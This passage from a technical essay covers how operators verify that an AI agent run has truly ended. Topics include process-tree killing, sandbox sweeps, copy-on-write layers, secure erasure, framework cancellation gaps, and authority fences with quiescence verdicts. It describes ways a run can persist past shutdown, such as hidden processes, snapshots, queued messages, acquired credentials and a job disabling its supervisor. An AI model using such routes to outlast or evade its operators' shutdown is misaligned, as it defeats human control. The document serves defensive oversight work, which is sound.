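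Each rank needs a lease, which is permission to act for a short time. In the tests, its supervisor sends a "heartbeat" message every second. A hardware device attached to the machine signs the message and reports its own state as CLEAN or DIRTY. A group of coordinator computers, which keep a shared record by voting, grants a lease in response to a CLEAN heartbeat. The supervisor works out when the lease ends by

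expiry = time it sent the heartbeat + length of the lease − safety margin.

The supervisor times the lease from the moment it sends the heartbeat, before any coordinator could have received it, so the rank stops before the lease expires by the coordinators' count. When a lease runs out, the supervisor pauses the rank. It kills the rank if the device is DIRTY or the coordinators have evicted the rank.

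CLEAN means that the device has not detected tampering with itself. It doesn't show that a rank exited cleanly, because a rank on a CLEAN device may have left files on the disk. A paused rank hasn't ended either, and it is still a live carrier because it can resume where it left off. When Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, all 16 agents paused within 8 seconds as their leases ran out, and they resumed about 2 seconds after the coordinators restarted.

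In another test, Metere detached the device while 16 ranks were running. The supervisors killed all of them, and killed the first one 293 milliseconds after the removal. Earlier runs took 285 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds. The software checks the device only about once a second, so the delay depends partly on when the removal happens and can exceed 293 milliseconds. That figure also doesn't measure how long the last rank took to die.

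The shared record took longer to update. A detached device can't sign a message reporting itself DIRTY, so the coordinators evicted the ranks only after 12 rounds of voting without a lease renewal, 12.9 seconds after the first kill. Anyone relying on the shared record would have seen dead ranks listed as members for several seconds, which is safer than live ranks missing from the list.

The agents started their own simulations, so killing only a rank's process was not enough. The program that launched these simulations ran its process manager in a separate session, so signals to the agent's process group didn't reach them. The supervisor now follows the links from parents to children through the whole process tree. It pauses every process, reads the tree again to find any new children, and then kills them all. If it killed a parent first, the kernel would give the children a new parent and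 the supervisor could no longer find them. An earlier version moved each rank's program into its own process group, and as a result 15 simulation processes kept running after their supervisors exited.

This method needs no administrator rights. But as Metere describes it, the method would presumably miss a process whose parent had already exited, because the link would be gone before the supervisor checked. A control group would still contain that process.

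Other processes stayed alive after finishing their work. In one run, two agents had each started awk, a text-processing command, without giving it a file to read. Awk waited for keyboard input that never came, which kept the agents alive for 941 and 1,461 seconds. In another case, a process had finished its work, but its open connection to the program that manages the hardware device kept the process, the rank and the whole job alive. Metere fixed both faults, and a connection now keeps a process alive only while a request is outstanding. Faults like these are another reason to put a time limit on every run.

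Metere has published the core code and the test scripts, which partly makes up for the lack of independent testing. However, all the tests used one machine and one device. The supervisor also runs under the same user account as the job, so a hostile job could stop its supervisor and continue without a lease. The coordinators would detect only that the rank had stopped renewing its lease.

### Runs that end only if somebody sweeps them up

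A run's environment can remain after the agent has exited. *Reaping & Retention (Advanced)*, from the documentation for TanStack's web development tools, describes "detached runs", in which an agent can keep working in its sandbox after the user closes the page. The sandbox has to survive the disconnection, so something else must destroy it later. TanStack supplies a function for this, but the application has to call it on a schedule, and "nothing warns you when you forget".

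If the developer forgets, the agent may finish and exit while its sandbox stays in place and keeps costing money. The run's log also stays open, so a program following it waits for a final event that never arrives.

When the function runs, it looks through the detached runs and decides what to do with each.

| State of the run | What the sweep does |
| --- | --- |
| The journal in the sandbox shows that the agent exited | Saves the transcript and destroys the sandbox |
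| The run has passed its time limit | Cancels it and destroys the sandbox |
| The agent is still working | Nothing |
| The sweep can't read the sandbox | Reports the state as "unknown" and does nothing else |

TanStack tells developers never to treat a failed check as proof that a run has finished. The same rule should apply to exit records, since "could not check" and "found nothing" are easy to confuse in a summary.

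If the time limit is *T* minutes and the sweep runs every *s* minutes, an abandoned run can last up to about *T* + *s* minutes, or about an hour if both are set to 30. A backlog can make it last longer, because each sweep handles only 25 runs by default.

Destroying a sandbox can also fail, and later sweeps don't try again. A line in the log is then the only sign that the sandbox still exists. Clean-up code is therefore not evidence that the clean-up happened. The operator could ask the sandbox provider for a list of all existing sandboxes and compare it with the list of runs that should be active. This would reveal both a forgotten schedule and a failed destruction.

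Some applications keep a sandbox alive and reuse it. The sweep doesn't remove old journals from these sandboxes, so records of earlier runs accumulate unless the developer schedules a separate function to delete them.

### Files and copy-on-write layers

An agent can act later without leaving any process running, for example by adding a command to a shell startup file, so the operator has to know which files the run changed.

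A copy-on-write layer makes this fairly easy. The original files appear editable to the agent, but the runtime never changes them. When the agent first writes to a file, the system copies the file into a separate layer and makes the change there. New files also go into the layer. If the agent deletes an original file, the system adds a marker that hides it. The agent sees one ordinary directory tree, while every other program still sees the originals.

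At the end of the run, the layer contains the run's lasting changes to those files. The operator can list them, commit some or all of them to the real files, or discard the whole layer. Sandlock offers these choices and can also keep the layer for inspection. In the sales summary example, the operator would commit summary.pdf and discard everything else. *C* ⊆ *D* is then true for these files because no undeclared change reaches them.

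This guarantee covers only the layer, so it excludes any folder that the operator mounts separately for writing. Discarding files also can't undo messages that the agent has already sent. Wang and Zheng note that Sandlock captures changes to files but not network effects.

Without such a layer, an operator can hash every file before the run and again afterwards. If *h*₀(*f*) and *h*₁(*f*) are the hashes of file *f* at these two times, the comparison reports every *f* for which

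*h*₀(*f*) ≠ *h*₁(*f*),

along with any file that exists at only one of the two times. Jing's check for the deleted decoy was a simple comparison of this kind. Like other measuring software, the program that does the hashing should be out of the agent's reach.

Comparing two hashes misses any change that was made and undone between them. Suppose an agent changes a payment program's settings at 10:15, the program reads them at 10:16, and the agent restores the original file at 10:17. The two hashes match, but the payment program has already acted on the false settings. Lampson's temporary file goes undetected for the same reason. A hash of a file's contents also doesn't reveal permission changes, so the operator should record permissions, owners and links as well.

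| What the run did | Hashes before and after | Copy-on-write layer | Log of every file operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left a new file | Found | Found | Found |
| Changed a file and restored it | Missed | Usually found, because a copy stays in the layer | Found |
| Created a temporary file and deleted it | Missed | Usually missed | Found |
| Changed only a file's permissions | Missed, unless recorded separately | Found | Found, if the log covers permissions |

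Copy-on-write also helps when a file is changed and then restored. The payment program would have used the original file throughout, so it would never have read the false settings. Prevention is more useful here than detection, so an operator who can use a copy-on-write layer should do so and keep the hashes as a check on it.

Other programs may change the original files while the agent works. If the agent started from Monday's version of a report and a colleague edited the report on Tuesday, committing the agent's version would erase the colleague's work. Before committing anything, the operator should compare the originals with their state at the start of the run.

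### A proof for JavaScript

*Transaction-based Sandboxing for JavaScript* (Keil and Thiemann, 2016) applies the same idea to objects in a program's memory and proves a result about it. Websites often load scripts from several companies, and each script can normally change anything on the page. The paper's sandbox, DecentJS, puts a proxy (a stand-in) around every outside object a script receives. When the script writes to the object, the proxy stores the new value in a "shadow object". When the script reads the object, the proxy returns the shadow value if one exists, or the original if not.

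In one example, a sandboxed function recalculates the values in a small tree of numbers. Printing the tree gives 0, 1, 0 inside the sandbox and 0, 0, 0 outside it. The website can then inspect a log of the function's effects and commit or roll back each one.

Formally, let σ be the contents of memory before a sandboxed call, σ′ the contents afterwards, and ρ the variables available to the code that makes the call. Keil and Thiemann prove that, if the call finishes,

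σ ≃ᵨ σ′,

which means that everything reachable from ρ is the same before and after. This property is called noninterference. Like the file hashes, it compares two moments. But the proxies send every write to a shadow object, so there is no temporary change to the original that could be missed. If the website then commits only declared changes, those will be the only changes to its memory.

The theorem doesn't cover a script that runs forever. A timeout would help, but JavaScript can't interrupt its own running code, so the timeout would have to come from outside. The proof also concerns a small model of the language, while the real sandbox depends on details the model omits. For example, DecentJS normally recompiles a function inside the sandbox, but it can't do so for functions built into the browser because their source code isn't available. It has to trust these functions or forbid them.

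Reviewing the effects also takes work, since loading a single date library produced 16 reads and 142 writes. Keil and Thiemann consider it impractical to review such a list by hand, so they let the website set rules. One rule commits a change to JavaScript's built-in date object only if it adds something new without replacing an existing function. This is similar to declaring an output in advance, except that the rule describes a type of change instead of naming each one.

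The website may commit code that runs later. For example, if it accepts a new date function, that function stays connected to the sandbox. DecentJS wraps whatever the website passes to the function, so later calls can change things only inside the sandbox. This is one way to accept a program as output and still limit what it can do after the run.

On a demanding set of benchmarks, programs ran about 8 times slower on average in the sandbox and about 33 times slower with detailed logging. One benchmark produced 51 million effects. This overhead may be fine for a short script, but it would be hard to accept for an agent's whole workload. The proof doesn't automatically extend to files, where other programs can act at the same time and the operating system offers many more ways to make changes.

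### Memory, disks and snapshots

When a process ends, the kernel takes back its memory. By default, Linux clears that memory before giving it to another program, but that may be much later. Until then, other programs can't ordinarily read the old data, but someone who controls the kernel can. Administrators can configure Linux to clear memory as soon as a process releases it, with some loss of speed.

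Disposing of a whole virtual machine is simpler. The host ends the process that runs the machine, releases its memory and deletes its virtual disk. This stops everything inside, even if the agent had taken control of the machine's kernel, because the host doesn't rely on any software inside the machine. But the evidence of deletion has to come from the host or its firmware, since the virtual machine no longer exists to provide it. If a cloud company owns the host, the customer may have only the company's statement as evidence.

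Deleting a file normally removes its name and marks its space as free, but the contents remain until the system reuses the space. Overwriting the file first is unreliable on solid-state drives, because they often write the new data elsewhere and leave the old data in place.

The usual solution is to encrypt the run's disk from the start with a key made for that run, and to destroy the key at the end. This makes the disk unreadable regardless of its size, along with any encrypted copies on other machines. However, the operator has to show that no copy of the key remains. The system that decrypts the disk needs the key in memory, so a saved copy of that memory may contain it. If the agent's own virtual machine does the decryption, an agent that controls the kernel can copy the key. Keeping the key in hardware that never releases it gives stronger evidence, because the operator then has to account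 for one device rather than every place the key might have gone.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a disk or of a whole running machine. Operators make snapshots for backups or to start new sandboxes quickly. A snapshot taken during a run may contain files that the operator later deleted. If it includes memory, it also contains the agent's running processes and possibly its access token. Anyone who restores that snapshot restarts the agent from that point. Such a snapshot is a carrier even when the machine's control group is empty. The coverage manifest should include where snapshots are stored.

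Shared caches can pass changes from one run to the next. Many operators keep downloaded software packages in a common folder so that each run can reuse them. An agent that can write to this folder could replace a package, and a later run would install the altered version. The operator can prevent this by sharing the folder as read-only and putting each run's additions in a copy-on-write layer. The processor's caches also briefly hold traces of recent data, and another program may be able to infer something about that data by measuring how quickly memory responds.

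The steps above may not clear the separate memory of a graphics processor or other accelerator. LeftoverLocals exposed data left in this kind of memory. If the model runs on the same machine, the operator should end every process that uses the accelerator and then clear or reset it. This is harder when several runs share one model. In Metere's tests, 16 agents used a single model server, so ending one agent would not have stopped the server and might not have removed that agent's prompts from its cache.

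### Proofs of secure erasure

Most of these checks require the operator to trust a kernel, a host or a piece of hardware. Proofs of secure erasure need much less trust. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed them for small devices such as sensors, which an attacker may have infected. They don't try to find the malicious software. They fill the device so completely that no room remains for it:

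1. The verifier, a separate computer, sends the device *n* random bits, where *n* is the size of all its writable memory.
2. The device writes the bits over everything in that memory.
3. The device sends the bits back.
4. The verifier compares them with the originals, and then loads new software.

Suppose malicious software on the device keeps *r* bits of old data. Only *n* − *r* bits of space remain, and random data can't be reliably compressed to fit. The software therefore lacks *r* bits of the answer and has to guess them, so

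*P*(passing) ≤ 2⁻ʳ.

The chance is at most 1 in 256 for a single byte of old data (*r* = 8) and about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for a 128-bit encryption key. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) states the general requirement that, at some step in every successful run, the verifier and the device must hold the same value, one as large as the device's writable memory.

Sending every bit back takes a small device a lot of energy and time. In Perito and Tsudik's more efficient version, the device returns a keyed digest, a short value computed from the whole memory and a key. The device must not have the key until the random data has arrived, or it could compute the digest as the data came in and throw the data away. A device that has kept *r* old bits lacks about *r* bits of what it needs to compute the digest. It could also guess the digest, with a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being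 right if the digest is *k* bits long. With the shorter reply, the proof depends on the digest being hard to compute without the data, an assumption the original version doesn't need.

Both versions need the verifier to know exactly how much memory the device has. They also assume that the attacker has changed only the device's software, and that a small read-only memory holds the routines for receiving and returning data. The device must get no outside help during the test, because it could keep its old data if it sent the random bits to another computer that answered for it. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) reports that all software-based protocols up to 2019 relied on this isolation. Enforcing it can mean jamming the device's radio or putting the device in a metal cage that blocks signals.

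Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replace isolation with a time limit. After filling the device with random data, the verifier asks for blocks chosen at random and measures how long each reply takes. A distant helper can't supply a missing block in time. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing and the device can't guess them, it passes *q* rounds with probability

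(1 − *f*)^*q*.

A device that lacks 1% of the blocks passes 100 rounds about 37% of the time, and it takes 459 rounds to bring that chance below 1%. Random requests are therefore much better at finding large leftovers than small ones.

Most of these assumptions fail on a cloud server. A virtual machine's memory isn't fixed, because the host can give it more or move some of it to disk. The host also controls the virtual hardware, so a verifier that suspects the host can't reasonably rule out hardware changes. The server also has a fast connection to thousands of others. A helper in the next rack could reply in microseconds, while the verifier may be many milliseconds away, so the verifier couldn't tell from timing whether the server had help. Sending enough data to fill the memory is less of an obstacle, since 64 GiB takes about 55 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection.

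Even a successful proof covers only the device's own memory, so it doesn't rule out copies sent elsewhere before the test. Bursuc and colleagues also distinguish these proofs from data-erasure tools, which are meant to defeat advanced forensic recovery. Perito and Tsudik's definition of an embedded device includes computer peripherals, so in a sealed runtime the method might suit a simple attached component with a fixed amount of memory and no network connection, though not the server itself.

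## How is it shown that nothing continues elsewhere?

Even after an operator kills every process from a run, discards its file changes and destroys its disk key, the run may still act through carriers on other companies' servers, such as a queued message, a webhook or a hotel reservation. To prevent this, the operator can have every service refuse anything that still relies on the run's authority once the run ends. Alternatively, the runtime can check the agent's outside actions before releasing them, so that fewer carriers are created. Both approaches are still mostly research prototypes, but the stop controls already in agent software are weaker than either.

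### What a stop button does

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that runs the control loop and offers ways to pause, cancel or time out a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. The tests use ordinary functions in place of an AI model, because the controls belong to the framework. Each function logs when its effect happens, such as when it would hand over an email for delivery. A framework fails the cancellation test if an effect happens after the framework has reported the run as cancelled. Each of the six failed in at least one configuration.

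| Framework | Effect after a reported cancellation? | Effect after the time limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes, from worker threads | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, from worker threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, from worker threads | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, from worker threads | No |
| CrewAI | Yes, from worker threads | Yes, and it reports the timeout only afterwards |
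| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes |

A worker thread is a separate line of execution inside a program. Python has no safe way to stop one by force, so a framework can mark a run as cancelled while the thread carries on and, for example, sends an email. Asynchronous Python functions can be interrupted while they wait, and these stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. The JavaScript version of LangGraph failed to stop even asynchronous functions. An operator would get the same confirmation whether or not the tool had stopped. The OpenAI framework avoids part of the problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

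Approval controls have a related gap. If an agent requests several actions in one step and one of them needs approval, the others can go ahead while a person decides. This happened in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action. CrewAI asks for a review only after the tool has run. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the approval request happened during the pause. An operator who rejects the request and ends the run may therefore wrongly believe that nothing has happened. Khan also connected real models to the frameworks, and 215 of 1,200 runs had an effect during the pause, on tasks designed to make this possible. In a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap didn't matter.

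Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a gate outside the framework that every effect has to pass through. It is the mediator of a sealed runtime with an added rule that blocks requests from a cancelled run. It adds about a millisecond to each write. In the tests it blocked every violation on all six frameworks, provided that no effect could bypass it. But a gate on the operator's side can't recall a request that another service has already accepted.

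### Cancelled, revoked and still running

When the work is already on someone else's server, the operator has to ask that server to stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) are common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other. Both let a client cancel a task, but Zhu and Wang point out that this is only a request, which the server may be unable to fulfil. OAuth, the usual standard for access tokens, lets a client revoke a token, but this doesn't necessarily revoke other tokens derived from it or stop a job already started with it.

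Their example of a remote worker with two grants of authority, A and B, shows how every local check can pass while the run continues. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | Event | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | Under A, the agent makes a reservation and queues a message telling the worker to confirm it | The queue has accepted the message |
| 10:05 | The operator cancels the task and gets an acknowledgement | The server accepted or attempted the cancellation |
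| 10:06 | The operator revokes the agent's token | The issuer no longer accepts that token |
| 10:07 | The agent's process ends | That process has ended |
| 10:20 | The worker reads the message and confirms the reservation | The run has had a new effect |

The operator's observations are all true, but they don't show whether any service would still accept an effect that relies on A. Revoking the token at 10:06 comes too late because the queue checked it at 10:00, and confirming the reservation may not require another check.

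### Retiring the run's authority

Zhu and Wang's protocol sets out to establish that fact. They call the result root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the original grant from which all the run's permissions derive, and the run is quiescent when no listed service can accept a new effect that relies on that grant. The protocol works as follows:

1. **Retire the grant.** A permanent ledger stores a version number for each grant. In one transaction, the ledger marks version *e* as retired, moves on to *e* + 1, and freezes two lists. One is the coverage manifest, and the other contains every message already sent between services under the old version.
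2. **Stop new grants.** From that moment, the issuer refuses to create, delegate, reactivate or widen any permission that relies on version *e*. Permissions that already exist continue to work for now.
3. **Put up fences.** Each service that could accept an effect installs a fence, a permanent rule that rejects anything relying on the retired version. Cancellation asks for work to stop, whereas a fence makes the service refuse the result even if the work continues.
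4. **Account for messages.** Every message on the frozen list must reach a recorded end. A listed service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under a deadline that the service enforces. If a service accepted the message, whatever the message started there also has to be accounted for.
5. **Combine the reports.** Each service signs a report of its fence, its remaining work and its messages. A separate verifier checks that the reports concern the same shutdown and together cover the whole manifest.

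In the example, suppose the ledger retires A at 10:06 and the reservation service puts up its fence at 10:10. If the worker tries to confirm the reservation at 10:20, the service refuses. If the worker had tried at 10:08, the service would have accepted, because retiring the grant and putting up the fence happen on different machines at different times.

The protocol doesn't hide this interval. Let *b*ₚ be the moment in service *p*'s own log when it installs the fence, and *k* any effect that *p* accepts on the retired authority. If the effect was still unfinished at the shutdown or arrived afterwards, then

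*k* must come before *b*ₚ in *p*'s log, and *p* must issue a signed receipt for *k*.

Each service orders only its own events, so the protocol doesn't depend on different companies' clocks being synchronized. The receipt records the operation, its effect and the authority it used.

A run can therefore be quiescent without having exited cleanly. Quiescence concerns live carriers, the set *L* in the definition of a clean exit. An effect that landed at 10:08 belongs in *C*, the changes attributable to the run, and the fence does not undo it. The operator can still compare the receipts with the declared output.

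The worker's legitimate work under B can continue because the protocol records which authority the worker used for each task. The service can move a task to B if B alone would have been enough, but only through a new authorization decision that keeps the operation the same and does not widen its permitted effects. If the task needed both A and B, retiring A removes the task's permission.

### Two empty queues

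The services' reports can all be true and still wrongly suggest, when combined, that all work has finished. For example, at 11:00 a queue sends its last message to the reservation service and reports that it is empty. The reservation service hasn't received the message yet, so it reports that it has no work. A second later the message arrives and starts a new task.

Computer scientists studied this problem long before AI agents, under the name termination detection. In 1980, Dijkstra and Scholten published a solution for a computation that starts in one process and spreads to others through messages. Each process acknowledges every message it receives, but it delays acknowledging the one that first woke it until it is idle and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. When the original process is idle and has all its acknowledgements, the whole computation has finished and no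 messages are in transit.

Another approach is to count messages sent and received, but one round of counting can miss a message in transit. Suppose a monitor checks the queue's count at 11:00, when the queue has sent one message. The queue then sends a second, which arrives at once. At 11:01 the first message is still in transit, and the monitor finds that the reservation service has received one message. The totals match even though they count different messages.

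In 1987 Mattern described a method that counts twice. Let *R*₁ be the total received according to the first round and *S*₂ the total sent according to the second. Let *R*(*t*) and *S*(*t*) be the true totals at some moment *t* between the rounds. Counts never fall, and no message arrives before someone sends it, so

*R*₁ ≤ *R*(*t*) ≤ *S*(*t*) ≤ *S*₂.

If *R*₁ equals *S*₂, then all four numbers are equal and no message was in transit at time *t*. In the example, *R*₁ is 1 and *S*₂ is 2, so the monitor can't yet declare the computation finished.

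Zhu and Wang track individual messages instead of totals, so one message can't make up for another. If *T* is the frozen list, their verifier requires

messages sent = *T* = messages with a recorded end,

with each message appearing exactly once.

Termination detection alone would not be enough for an AI-driven process. Every process can be idle and every channel empty while a timer is set to start a job the next morning. A worker may also be busy all day with work unrelated to the run. The protocol therefore checks what each service would still accept, rather than whether processes are active.

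### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

The verifier first looks for proof that something is still live, such as an open task, a message with no recorded end or an effect that a service accepted after its fence. If it finds any, the verdict is "not quiescent". If it finds none but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, the verdict is "indeterminate". The verdict is "quiescent" only if the set of reports is complete and consistent.

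| State of the evidence about A | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Every service has a fence, and the reservation service rejected the message | Quiescent |
| The reservation service accepted the message before its fence, issued a receipt, and has no further work from it | Quiescent |
| Every service has a fence, but the message is still in transit | Not quiescent |
| The reservation service hasn't replied, and there is no other sign of live work | Indeterminate |
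| The reservation service hasn't replied, and another service reports an open task | Not quiescent |

The two unfavourable verdicts require different responses. "Not quiescent" means there is work that somebody has to end or move to another grant. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, and obtaining it might show that nothing was wrong.

A timeout must never change either of them to "quiescent". If the reservation service hasn't replied for an hour, it may have finished everything, or it may have lost its connection while the message waits on its disk. Waiting another hour won't show which happened. Counting silence as success would also favor services with poor connections. In a smaller example of the same mistake from Khan's tests, a program receives a timeout error and the tool sends its email afterwards.

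If a service itself rejects every use of a permission after noon, the passing of noon is evidence that nothing continues under that permission, provided that the service's clock is reliable and the expiry also applies to work already started. The leases in Metere's supercomputer system rely on similar reasoning.

This strictness means some runs may never get a favourable verdict. Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier will eventually reach "quiescent" only if the services recover, messages arrive or expire, and the remaining work ends. A service that goes offline permanently can leave the verdict indeterminate forever. The operator may still accept the risk and close the case, but should record that as a decision and leave the verdict unchanged.

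### A service that gives no evidence

Some services have no way to list unfinished jobs, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can reliably certify such a service, however carefully they examine everything else.

A service may have nothing left from the run, or it may have a job that will use the run's authority tomorrow. If the service gives no information that would distinguish these cases, a verifier has the same evidence in both and must answer "quiescent" with the same probability *q*. A verifier that never gives a false certificate must have *q* = 0, so it can't certify the service even when nothing is left.

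A more intelligent verifier would face the same limit, because the necessary evidence doesn't exist. The service has to change. If it provided a complete list of remaining work, the verifier could tell whether any job remains. A fence would make a remaining job harmless even if nobody ever finds it.

Operators can find out before a run which services offer these features. They can leave the others off the allowed list, or accept in advance that the verdict will be indeterminate. Keeping the only real credential in the mediator, as Airlock does, lets the operator block new requests to such a service, but it doesn't remove a job the service has already scheduled under its own authority.

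### Seventeen cases without a provider

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases. The most informative cases compare three ways of stopping the same effect. A separate worker process first schedules the effect and confirms it is ready. The controller then sends a cancellation, and the test continues only if the worker acknowledges it before delivering the effect.

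| What the controller did | Cases | Did the late effect get through? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Cancelled it and retired the grant | 1 | Yes |
| Cancelled it, retired the grant and put up a fence | 2 | No |

The effect was already scheduled in every case, so the difference was due to the fence. The fence also worked in a case where the ledger restarted, and in another where a second process had opened the ledger before the shutdown and was using outdated information. The other cases covered missing evidence, work under two grants and repeated requests for a certificate. All 17 cases had the expected outcome.

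A second program, written without the first one's code, checked the records and agreed on all 17. Zhu and Wang then altered records in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the shutdown, and recalculated all the hashes so that the altered records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44, which it could do only by detecting that the events themselves broke the rules. This is a stronger test than looking for a broken hash.

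No real provider took part. The "services" were labels in a local program and the effects were entries in a file, with no network requests, real credentials or payments. The same two authors also chose the cases and the alterations. The results show that the logic works as designed and that a fence can stop an effect that cancellation misses, but not that a bank, an email company or a cloud host could or would want to supply the reports the protocol needs. The proofs also assume that the manifest lists every service the run's authority could reach.

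Bounded Agent Closure, which Moon Lee published in 2026 through the RISU Institute, concentrates on checking evidence and doesn't carry out the shutdown. As Zhu and Wang describe it, the method sorts evidence under authority, execution, commitments and operational state, then checks it against a declaration of what "closed" should mean. They see it as complementary to their protocol, which retires the grant, installs the fences and produces evidence that a separate checker could examine.

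Official guidance is less specific. *Decommission*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, tells agencies to shut down an agent's processes securely and to remove or repurpose the tools, logs and resources unique to it. An agency could follow this guidance carefully and still miss a webhook that nobody knew the agent had registered.

### Holding effects back

With fences, the agent acts first and the operator then tries to find everything it started. A transaction reverses this order. Databases use transactions to group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Two recent systems apply this idea to an agent's outside actions.

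In Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, the example is an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix treats these actions differently according to whether someone can undo them:

- It makes reversible changes immediately and undoes them if the transaction fails. The agent gets a real hotel booking, which Atomix cancels if the flight isn't available.
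- It holds irreversible actions, such as the email, and tells the agent that they are in a queue. They leave only when the transaction succeeds.
- It delays some local changes, such as file writes, and discards them if the transaction fails.

Before a transaction can succeed, Atomix "seals" it, which here means that the transaction can't add any more actions. It also has to establish that no earlier work can still interfere. Each piece of work gets a number, and a resource's "frontier" reaches *e* only when every transaction numbered below *e* that touches the resource has finished. A transaction *T* with number *e*(*T*) can succeed only if

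frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or changed.

Like the accounting of messages between services, this rule relies on evidence that earlier work has ended, and a long wait is no substitute.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix by giving each of an agent's tool calls a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes. With six other recovery methods, it completed between 0% and 7%. A seventh method, which restores the agent from a saved checkpoint, completed 16 tasks, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

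Failed transactions can still leave something behind. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other people can see the booking before Atomix cancels it. If a transaction sends one email and then fails to send a second, the first can't be unsent. Atomix reports such leftovers to the operator, and these reports would be useful in an exit record. The prototype runs in a single process and depends on developers to classify each action correctly. If someone marks an email as reversible, Atomix will send it immediately.

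*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back all outside effects until it can examine the whole task. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password, summarises the log and prepares a message for the team. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the password. Cordon records that the summary came from the log and the message from the summary. It keeps the message in an outbox and any file changes in a temporary copy, then checks the whole chain before releasing anything.

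Plain execution let a forbidden effect through in all 45 risky workflows. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect occurred, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built those comparison methods themselves, so the figures don't measure how commercial products would perform.

Holding effects back has a large advantage when a run ends suddenly. If the operator kills an agent whose emails are still in an outbox, the emails don't go out. With fences, they would go out unless someone stopped them in time. But the outbox is a carrier if any program could still release its contents, so the operator has to empty or lock it and record that they did.

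An outbox suits actions whose results the agent doesn't need straight away. An agent can continue without knowing whether its email has arrived, but it may need a real confirmation number before it can book the next part of a trip. An outbox also doesn't help with access tokens that the operator issued before the run. Somebody still has to revoke those.

### When nobody knows whether a request went through

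A system that holds back its effects still has to release some of them eventually, and it can crash while doing so. Suppose the mediator sends a payment request and crashes before the reply arrives. When it restarts, it has no record of whether the payment went through. Resending the request could cause a second payment, while assuming the first one failed could leave a payment undeclared.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that records its intended action, sends the request to the provider, and then records the outcome. If it crashes after sending the request but before recording the outcome, the outcome stays "unknown" after the restart. The runtime may ask the provider for a receipt if the provider supports it, but it may not assume that nothing happened or blindly resend the request. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for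 Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) follows the same rule. It labels each outcome as committed, aborted or indeterminate, and never infers from a timeout what the receiver did.

Current frameworks don't always prevent repeated effects. In Khan's tests, both versions of LangGraph reran the interrupted step from the beginning after a person approved an action, repeating an effect that came before the approval request. Three other frameworks avoided this by saving the completed work.

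If it is unknown whether a run made a payment, the clean-exit verdict should be indeterminate. Agent libOS preserves the record of this uncertainty through a crash, so a later summary can't report the run as having made no payment. Zhang says that the system can't undo irreversible effects, and that an administrator with access to its database could alter the records. An operator would therefore need to store the records somewhere safer before using them as evidence.

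### Things the agent has acquired

An agent may also obtain something that brings new powers with it, such as a cloud server, an account or another agent. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 20 dollars on a server that can only read data. The price, seller and receipt are all correct, so every check on the purchase succeeds. But the server comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, which give the agent far more authority than anyone intended.

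A refund returns the money, but the credential that came with the purchase may continue to work. An exit check that covers only the account balance won't detect this. Free resources are even easier to miss, since an agent could sign up for four workers under different names without spending anything.

The proposed solution is to quarantine each new resource when it arrives. A broker stores the resource's credentials where the agent can't reach them, queries the provider to find out what the resource can do, and compares the result with what the task permits. If the resource passes, the agent gets a handle that works only through the broker. The broker checks the permission again each time the agent uses the handle.

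In tests of the rules, the system accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Another 18 cases covered the path from an agent's tool call to starting a Docker container on a local machine. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. As with the quiescence protocol, the authors chose these cases in advance, and the guarantee applies only if every acquisition goes through the broker.

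Quarantine makes the end of a run easier to check because the operator doesn't have to search for everything the agent acquired. The broker has a list of active resources and the grant that paid for or permitted each one, so the operator can block the handles and ask each provider to delete the resource. The list should also include resources that never left quarantine, because a server the agent was never allowed to use may still be running.

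## What belongs in an exit record, and who should write it?

By the end of a run, an operator may have dozens of pieces of evidence, such as the time the control group became empty, a list of changed files, the mediator's log and signed reports from outside services. The exit record collects these so that someone who was not involved in the run can check whether the exit was clean.

Before collecting records, the operator has to decide what the records should establish. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent can't be checked until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet this standard, and neither does "The run exited cleanly" unless the operator adds what the run was allowed to leave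 behind, where people looked, and what would count as a failure. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, for some uses from December 2027, but Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

### The ten fields

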